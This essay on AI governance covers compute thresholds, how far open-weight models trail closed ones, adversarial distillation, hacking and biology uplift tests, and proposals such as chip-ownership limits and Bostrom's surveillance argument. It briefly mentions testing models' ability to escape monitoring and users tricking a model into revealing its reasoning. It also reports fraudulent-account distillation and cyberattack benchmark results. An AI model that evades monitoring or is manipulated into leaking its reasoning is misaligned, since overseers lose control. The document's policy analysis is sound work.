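Compute does not seem to be losing value for the leading companies. Kaplan's December post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to run the experiments that produce better methods. If so, the actors with the most compute will also tend to have the best methods, at least until those methods leak or someone publishes them.

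### A threshold that drifts both ways

Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had recorded on his blog an earlier statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic said then that future models would be much bigger.

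California's threshold counts compute from the later stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's figure does too, so the two are comparable. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not count as frontier models in California. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models passed the threshold, and its largest probably do, but a company that made only models like the smaller ones would have no duties under the law. More of the Claude models would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25, though Anthropic has not said how far below 10^26 the smaller ones were.

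backslashN worries that the disclosure undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers share new methods openly, on the theory that governments could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less compute than its designers thought, clusters that nobody watches could become dangerous much sooner.

In a forum reply, Vladimir Nesov thought it depended on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. He supposed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, might have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but the example is a fair correction, because a run of that size would cost about $80 million at the price projected for 2026, far more than a small actor could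 afford.

Other critics argue that compute thresholds cover too many companies. A draft federal bill circulating in late 2026 would have set its limit at 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser, as saying the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley." EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed limit, and that compliance costs would favor the best-funded labs.

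Sacks's complaint and Kaplan's disclosure illustrate the two sides of the dilemma that Ball described in 2024. Both problems can arise in the same year, and a regulator who raises the threshold to spare small developers lets more capable models fall below it.

President Biden's order set the threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. To mark the same level of capability in December 2026, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or 4 × 10^23 if it falls sixfold. To mark the frontier, it would have to rise to about 10^27, if Sacks's figure is right.

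Some bills have used a minimum training cost to correct the drift. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball described how later versions of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. Because chips get cheaper, that floor would have raised the compute threshold automatically. At the prices projected earlier, $100 million buys about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2029. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that run would produce a model that needed nearly 8 × 10^28 FLOP in 2024, almost 800 times the bill's original threshold. The floor would protect startups but also exempt very capable models.

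Inflation has kept lowering the real value of the $10,000 cash threshold, so it covers more ordinary people. The Treasury could reverse this by linking the threshold to consumer prices, but no single index would do the same for compute. Consumer prices took more than fifty years to rise eightfold, whereas the compute needed for a given capability falls eightfold in 23 months if it falls threefold each year.

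Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Ball noted that OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which improve their answers by reasoning for longer, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, although the bill was meant for the next generation of models. Barnett adds that if longer reasoning can make a model dangerous, governments may have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Small users could be spared this monitoring, since reasoning long enough to be dangerous might need a large cluster.

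Kaplan would base limits on more than one measure. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes to combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, tests of its ability to escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successor, with independent evaluators who have access to the labs' internal processes. Such tests would measure capability directly, so neither cheaper chips nor better methods would make them obsolete. But evaluators have to know that a model exists before they can test it, which is easy at a company like Anthropic but much harder when the model is on two servers in a rented office.

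## What small actors can do with open-weight models

A small actor with two servers doesn't have to wait years for training to get cheaper, because other developers have already trained capable models and put the weights online. Those developers paid for the chips, engineers and failed experiments, and anyone can download the result almost free. A training threshold doesn't apply to someone who only downloads a model. Adapting the model to a new purpose takes some compute, but very little compared with the original training run. Banking has no equivalent, since a depositor can't copy someone else's money.

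Many of the original runs also stayed below the legal thresholds. Epoch AI's compute estimates for strong open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 include DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24 FLOP), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10^24) and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24), all below the EU threshold of 10^25. At the 2024 price of $155 million for 10^26 FLOP, the final run for Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $9 million. By releasing its weights, the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave small actors with $3 million a model whose final run would have cost three times their budget.

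A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor what customers ask, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It permanently loses those options if it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

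### How far open models trail closed ones

The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on December 3. He took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

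Other measurements give similar lags. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks each model can finish.

Scores on public tests probably overstate how good open models are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference when it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered 91% of a public set of graduate-level science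 questions correctly, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, it scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8, although Z.ai had described its model as roughly on a par with Anthropic's at coding.

Models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that such models match the frontier within a year or less. This is the newest figure for them, and it is 16 months old. It may also understate the lag in practical work, since small models are the easiest to tune to well-known tests.

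Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the lag in hacking ability specifically at six to seven months.

| Measurement | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, combined index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open model, same index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Average of leading open models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
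| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Models that fit one consumer card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | a year or less |

All of these figures compare open models with publicly available closed models. Developers may have reached the same scores months earlier with unreleased models, so the first people to see a new danger could have somewhat longer to prepare than the table suggests. Toner's adaptation buffer for defenders would still be under a year on most of them.

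### The hardware needed to run one

To run a model at a useful speed, a user has to fit all its parameters in the chips' memory. A trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each take up a terabyte, and Barnett puts the best open models at about that size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold the parameters.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s without registering them. Those chips can hold a terabyte model, with 280 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. Training such a model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a government that watched only large clusters would detect the training but not the use. The thirteen H100s needed to hold the model cost about $400,000 at 2025 prices. The training cost estimate of $155 million for 29,000 chips over a hundred days implies a rent of about $2.20 per chip-hour, or just under $700 a day for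 thirteen. At that rate, a small actor with $3 million could rent them for about twelve years.

The largest open models have since outgrown the treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the chipmaker AMD, Moonshot compressed them to about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 H100s. AMD has shown the model running on eight of its newer chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, or 2,304 in total. A limit meant for hidden training sites would therefore also cover the machine needed to run the best open model.

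| Model | Size of weights | H100s that can hold it | Within the 16-chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 560 GB | 7 | yes |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026), at 4 bits | 550 GB | 7 | yes |
| A model of one terabyte | 1,000 GB | 13 | yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026), at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 | no |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026), as released | 1,560 GB | 20 | no |

These counts cover only the weights. The engineering site sysdesign-wiki lists eight H100s as the practical minimum for Kimi K2.5, before allowing for long conversations.

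If the treaty were in force today, an unregistered owner could run Ergo, which is six months behind the frontier, but would struggle to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is three months behind. But the owner could compress Kimi K3.1 Pro to 3 bits per parameter, which would shrink it to about 1,050 gigabytes and let it fit on 14 chips, with some loss of quality. An owner willing to run it much more slowly could also keep part of the weights in ordinary server memory, which the treaty doesn't count.

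The Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, concludes that consumer graphics cards have practically no chance of running Kimi K3.1 Pro. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 44 of them even at 4 bits. One card can easily hold a model like Google's Gemma 4 31B, which needs about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits but is far less capable.

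### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation may be part of the reason open-weight developers lag only slightly. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models, using accounts that break their terms of service.

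CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a competitor can use a stronger model at several points in training a weaker one. The stronger model can write new practice problems and solutions, and it can reveal its step-by-step reasoning if the user tricks it into doing so. It can also remove errors and duplicates from a dataset and grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

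Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens for one stage of training its R1 model. A third of the Claude total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, so CNAS overstates the difference when it writes that even a third would exceed DeepSeek's figure "by orders of magnitude."

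The way these companies allegedly got the data looks more like smurfing than any of the chip-smuggling cases do. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, each of which could pass for an ordinary customer, and when the provider closed one, another took its place. A buyer can also split requests for the same American model among Microsoft, Amazon and the model's developer, so that each company sees only a fraction of them. Privacy commitments and legal limits make it hard for the companies to share what they see. MiniMax also adapted quickly when Anthropic released a new model during its campaign, moving nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

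In April 2026 the White House accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. In talks that July, Chinese officials responded by defending distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). On September 8 three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The officials have a point, since distillation is not itself illegal, but their defense does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

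It is less clear how much the practice matters. Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. CNAS concedes that outsiders can't measure the effect. Measuring it would take two training runs of the same model, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied those skills or gave them more priority.

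Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier, despite using about 1/86 as much estimated training compute. Epoch AI marks the Grok 4 estimate as speculative, and algorithmic progress probably accounts for some of the difference. If American companies managed to stop distillation, open-weight models might fall further behind, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

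All the accused are large companies that hid behind fronts. Several of them publish the weights afterwards, though, so anyone, including small actors, can download a model with skills that began in a closed American one.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

A capable model is dangerous only if it helps someone do harm they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best direct test of this in biology, a randomized trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted hands-on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. About half of them could use AI language models, while the others had only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

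Only 5.2% of the group with AI (four people) and 6.6% of the group without it (five people) finished the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI having lowered people's chances by about a quarter or having more than doubled them.

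The trial does show that models with high scores on written biology tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in the summer of 2025, as many people had feared they would.

The trial is weaker evidence about the end of 2026. So few participants finished that even a doubling, from five people to ten, would not have been statistically significant in groups this size. Models have also improved since then. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches what closed models could do in September 2026, more than a year after the trial, so a small actor can now download a considerably stronger model than the participants used. The trial also tested novices, and a person with some training might gain more from the same advice, or might not need it.

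There is little evidence on open models in particular. CAISI put a set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, which answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right, so the test doesn't show whether they would have helped anyone in a lab. A user would still need materials and practical skill, which AI models don't supply.

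### Hacking with a downloaded model

Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory, so a model's abilities translate more directly into harm. AISI tests these abilities on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026, reached step 11 on average.

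Kimi K3 did better a month later, averaging 17 steps and taking over the whole network in one of ten attempts in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best had succeeded six and seven times out of ten in earlier tests. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, badly defended company systems on its own if somebody told it to and gave it access to the network. Real networks are often harder than The Last Ones, which has no human defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a route its designers built in.

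Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing new attack code. The institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and it never took control of the program, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached much the same conclusion. In the company's tests, Kimi K3 sustained long attacks far more reliably than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the problems in the hardest set.

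The gap seems to have narrowed within three months. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so as not to push the limits of what open models can do, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

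Moonshot deserves credit for removing the data and for reporting how little that achieved. The removal took away about ten percentage points, while the company's other work since July added nearly fifty. Users who want the extra hacking skill can also download DeepSeek's model, so one company's restraint has little effect unless the others join in.

Those gains came mostly from further training of a model that was already public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on the later stages of training. Anyone else could have started from the same weights. However, Moonshot hasn't said what the extra training cost, and it may have been far beyond a small actor's means. Tests at release can therefore underestimate what a model will be able to do after others train it further.

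The most worrying result about small actors comes from an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix before ordinary users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work out from the fix what was broken. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that work after a single click by the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Having the fix gave the model a large head start over someone who has to find an unknown flaw, and the researchers directing it knew what to ask for. But many individuals could afford $1,000, and many teenagers also know what to ask for.

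Defenders can use open-weight models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and Cisco has released open models that hunt for vulnerabilities in code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox result suggests shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. A browser maker can probably do that, but it would be much harder for hospitals with old equipment, which are the kind of weakly defended target that Kimi K3 could already handle in July.

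The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of new models before release, but it reportedly covers only closed ones.

### One user and an operation at scale

If Kryś and colleagues are right that most actors can't afford to run even an open-weight model at scale, governments can leave individual users alone and still reach anyone who attempts large-scale use.

The hardware figures support this for operations that need many copies at once. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out computing power, says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for offering Kimi K3 to the public. Someone who wanted to run a thousand copies of the model, each on its own 20 H100s, would need 20,000 chips and about $1 million a day in rent. That many chips is two-thirds of a cluster that could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in a hundred days, and a cloud provider would notice a rental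 of that size.

Most crimes don't require a thousand separate copies, though. A single installation can work on many requests at once, and one attack doesn't use much computing. AISI allows each model up to 100 million tokens to attack its simulated network. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, at roughly two operations per parameter, so a full attempt takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is six hours of work for one H100 at peak speed, and a five-hundredth of the smallest amount the draft treaty would regulate. No proposed threshold could distinguish such a job from ordinary chatbot traffic.

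Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Someone with $10,000 could pay for more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2, or about 8,400 with the weaker DeepSeek model. If one in ten attempts succeeded against poorly defended targets, as with Kimi K3 in the laboratory, a small gang could break into a good number of companies without owning any chips.

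Those are the prices the models' developers charge to run them on their own servers, so a gang paying them would be sending its plans to a company that can read its requests and close its account. The gang could instead rent chips and run the model itself, in which case the chip provider would see only a small, steady job. Buying the chips would leave even less of a trail, but thirteen H100s cost $400,000. The extra cost of privacy would constrain a teenager but have little effect on a criminal group that already earns millions from ransomware.

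The argument about scale is more reassuring for some harms than for others. It works well for AI research. Barnett fears that a released model good enough to automate research could speed up progress without any further large training runs, but a small actor running one or two copies could not compete with companies that have hundreds of thousands of chips. The argument works fairly well for defrauding a million people at once, since the operator has to pay for a million conversations. It doesn't work for someone who wants help with a single pathogen and has months to ask questions, because one copy of the model is enough.

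## Whether dangerous small actors would require watching individuals

If an attack needs only one copy of a downloaded model, neither a training threshold nor a cloud provider's records will reveal the attacker. A government that feared such attacks might decide to watch people instead of computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for doing so in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an article about technology in general that mentions AI only in passing.

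### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

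Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition," in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

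Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, and thinks this group could plausibly include more than one person in a million. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. How much damage they could do depends on the technology available. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a germ that could kill billions, a single success would be enough, and Bostrom would expect civilization to fall within a few years.

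He doubts that milder remedies would work against every such technology. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea. Punishment doesn't deter people who accept their own destruction. Halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, since nobody knows whether a new weapon would take a thousand attackers or one. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already widely available.

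That leaves preventive policing, in which states monitor citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon," everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious scenes to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, the whole world could have them for less than 1% of its GDP. Every state would have to take part, because a pandemic could start in the one that refused. States would also have to build the system early, because building it takes years and a dangerous recipe could appear on a blog with only days of warning. Bostrom suggests that they could keep it on standby, but admits that even an idle system makes oppression more likely.

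He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He doesn't judge whether the benefits of surveillance on this scale would outweigh its drawbacks, and says only that the hypothesis is one reason for it.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger seriously. He assumed the opposite for most of his life, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, and thinks the past hundred years of science should make people doubt it. But he points out that whether a cheap recipe for catastrophe exists depends on more than the laws of physics. A germ causes a pandemic only if people's immune systems can't cope with it, and fire does less harm in a city with firefighters and fire-resistant buildings. If he is right, governments can make the world less vulnerable without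 watching anyone. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. His case for policing is strongest where protection is impossible or comes too late.

Nielsen is wary of ubiquitous surveillance because of its history, including the Stasi and the KGB. He asks, without offering a design, whether someone could build a system that suppressed catastrophic risks and left people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition, because it suggests that nobody has tried very hard to build a better system.

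In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to individuals and warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance.

Bostrom's argument also requires far better detection than any existing system provides. Suppose software watched 8 billion people, found all 8,000 planning an attack, and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom supposes that the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter, but only after attackers had ruined a few great cities. Rare misses would matter too, because if eight people could each start a pandemic and the system stopped each with 99% reliability, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one succeeded.

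Banks' monitoring can make crime more expensive and help investigators afterwards, but it falls far short of catching every criminal. Bostrom's argument therefore gives little support to a bank-style system for AI users, which would intrude on everyone and still miss some of the people it was meant to stop.

Open-weight models are becoming as easy to obtain as glass and batteries, but a biological attack also takes materials and laboratory skill, which most novices in the 2025 trial lacked with or without AI. A cyberattack takes little besides the model and a computer, but an attack on a hospital falls far short of Bostrom's definition of devastation, and its victims can usually repair their systems. Neither case meets his conditions today, though biology is likelier to meet them later, since a single successful attack could cause devastation on that scale.

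### Three ways to reach an individual

People who worry that AI oversight will "reach individuals" may have quite different things in mind:

- **Identification:** a supplier has to find out who its customer is.
- **Monitoring:** somebody examines what the customer does and may report it.
- **Restriction:** the law limits what a person may own.

US banking law does the first two to nearly everyone with an account, but it sets no limit on how much cash a person may own.

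The government does all this through intermediaries. Customers file nothing, and most never learn that a report about them exists. The main duty that binds depositors directly is the ban on structuring. Working through intermediaries can still harm customers, such as those whose banks close their accounts. But a government that regulates suppliers doesn't need an official to visit every customer.

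AI companies already monitor individuals without a law requiring it. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Canada. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a blog post, recounts that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided that the posts didn't show a credible or imminent plan. This process is close to filing a suspicious activity report, and it involves the same difficulty of judging intent from a pattern. Nobody can monitor a person who runs an open-weight model at home in this way.

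Under rules that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 for selling certain chips to China, chipmakers must also collect bank-style information about their customers and show that those customers do the same with theirs, according to the same post. In *Algorithms of Evasion* (2026), a paper for the British defense institute RUSI, Aaron Arnold wants governments to set "compute-KYC" and liability standards for cloud companies, and "know-your-API" standards for companies that sell access to models over the internet. Arnold warns that banks need better identity checks to withstand deepfakes. A cloud company that copied the banks' checks would need the same improvements.

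### Limits on what people may own

Some proposals go further than banking law by restricting hardware. One is the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, which its drafters intended that ordinary people would never cross by accident. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk," though they think it would create less of that risk than the present course does.

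Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest about half that limit. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, says it should be illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000. They concede that "something would be lost," but argue that it is better to hamper a few people's projects with a limit that is too low than to kill everyone with one that is too high.

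This reasoning would support a limit of four chips, and then two, as long as each cut hampered only a few more people. Very few households own even one H100, so that condition sets no obvious stopping point. The eight-chip limit is also meant to stop people from building new models, so it does little about the use of existing ones. For example, eight H100s can hold the compressed version of Amazon Ergo.

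AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Astral Codex Ten argues that these rules would not amount to a surveillance state, comparing them to US controls on Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, but the drug stays cheap and most people don't notice the controls.

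The post's comparison between chip rules and Xanax controls is good, but less reassuring than the post suggests. Pharmacies enter each sale of Xanax in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the system does record individual patients. The post also concedes that doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. Chip rules would spare ordinary people mainly because they don't buy H100s. In a forum discussion titled *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A argues instead that the surveillance risks would be even worse under the alternatives.

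The table compares how far these measures reach.

| Measure | Whom it identifies | What it monitors | Limit on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking rules | everyone with an account | their transactions | none |
| Egan and Heim's cloud duties | heavy users of rented chips | their total compute | none |
| Seferis and Fist's plan | cloud customers, by number | jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more | none |
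| AI Futures Project's Plan A | chip makers, chip buyers and data centers | data centers that train AI | resale only with permission |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | owners of larger clusters | those clusters, and AI research | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's limit | owners of larger clusters | those clusters | about 8 H100s |
| Bostrom's Panopticon | everyone | everything they do | none |

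Every AI proposal in the table would cover fewer people than a bank does, but a person who wants to own nine chips would lose a freedom that bank depositors keep.

### If one consumer card is enough

The hardware limits stay narrow only while dangerous training needs hardware that few people own. A good consumer graphics card is about a tenth as fast as an H100, so 16 H100s equal roughly 160 cards and eight equal about 80. If algorithmic progress continued until one card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, millions of gamers would already own the necessary hardware.

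The 16-chip limit would then have to fall to less than one card, which would break the drafters' promise to ordinary people, because anyone with a gaming computer would violate the treaty by accident. Shops could register buyers, as pharmacies do, but a list of everyone who owns a graphics card doesn't show who is training a model. To find that out, somebody would have to monitor what people did on their own machines, which would be close to Bostrom's solution. Barnett, who helped to draft the treaty, thinks compute oversight would probably be infeasible by that point.

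Plan A's provisions for consumer hardware address a different danger, the training of a frontier model on many linked devices. Its designers estimate that this would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could link in secret. If consumer devices were on course to be produced at about twice the current rate, they would cap production with tradeable permits or redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and says nobody would need a license for a laptop. These measures would not stop anyone from training a model on a single card they already own. Plan A would also make AI companies publish their research, which would help small groups train better models on the hardware they have.

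Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the need for enormous computing power to last. Even if governments banned new language models, they write, people could study the existing ones and find more efficient methods that evade monitoring. They therefore want to ban research as well, and Barnett would similarly restrict it.

A research ban reaches individuals, and it intrudes more than a limit on chips because it restricts what people may study and publish. In the United States it would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. But it would cover a much smaller group than a rule on graphics cards, at least while few people have the skill to make training much more efficient. Once AI systems can do this research themselves, a government would have to monitor who uses them for it.

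At current estimates of algorithmic progress, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will need only one card in about three to ten years. If no catastrophic capability exists yet, it will take longer for one to become possible on a single card.

### When enforcement costs more than a government can bear

Governments might run out of money or patience well before that. Sytsma, the RAND economist who treats compute controls as a way to buy time, models how this happens. Each actor weighs a capability's value to it against the cost. As the cost falls, more actors decide the capability is worth having, including more whom the government doesn't want to have it. Enforcement has to hold back this growing group. If the burden exceeds what the government can sustain, the controls fail even without a change in policy.

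Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten dangerous actors want a capability that costs $155 million, and that each halving of the price doubles their number. Cheaper chips and better methods together might cut the price fourfold a year. At that rate, the capability would cost about $150,000 after five years, and about 10,000 dangerous actors would want it. If investigating each one cost $100,000, the cost of investigating them all would rise from $1 million to about $1 billion. An export control that doubled the price would halve the number of actors, but the price would return to its earlier level within six months.

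Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Checks by suppliers are one candidate. If a cloud company can verify a customer for $100, checking all 10,000 dangerous actors would cost $1 million, but the company can't tell in advance which customers are dangerous, so it has to check the harmless ones too, as banks do.

In the model, investigating people one at a time is the first kind of enforcement to fail. Bostrom's Panopticon avoids this problem by automating the work, and he expects cameras, data storage and AI analysis to keep getting cheaper. If he is right, cost will not stop a government from watching everyone, and the decision will depend on how much freedom people will give up.

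Sytsma doesn't treat failure as inevitable, because it requires several conditions to hold at once and policy can influence most of them. For the long run, he advises moving from control of the models to control of the things that turn them into harm.

### Rules for firms and for releases

Governments can also put duties on the companies that create new capabilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a law covering any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power, whatever model it trains. Only five to ten American companies currently build frontier systems. Dean Ball is also the critic who predicted that compute thresholds would fail.

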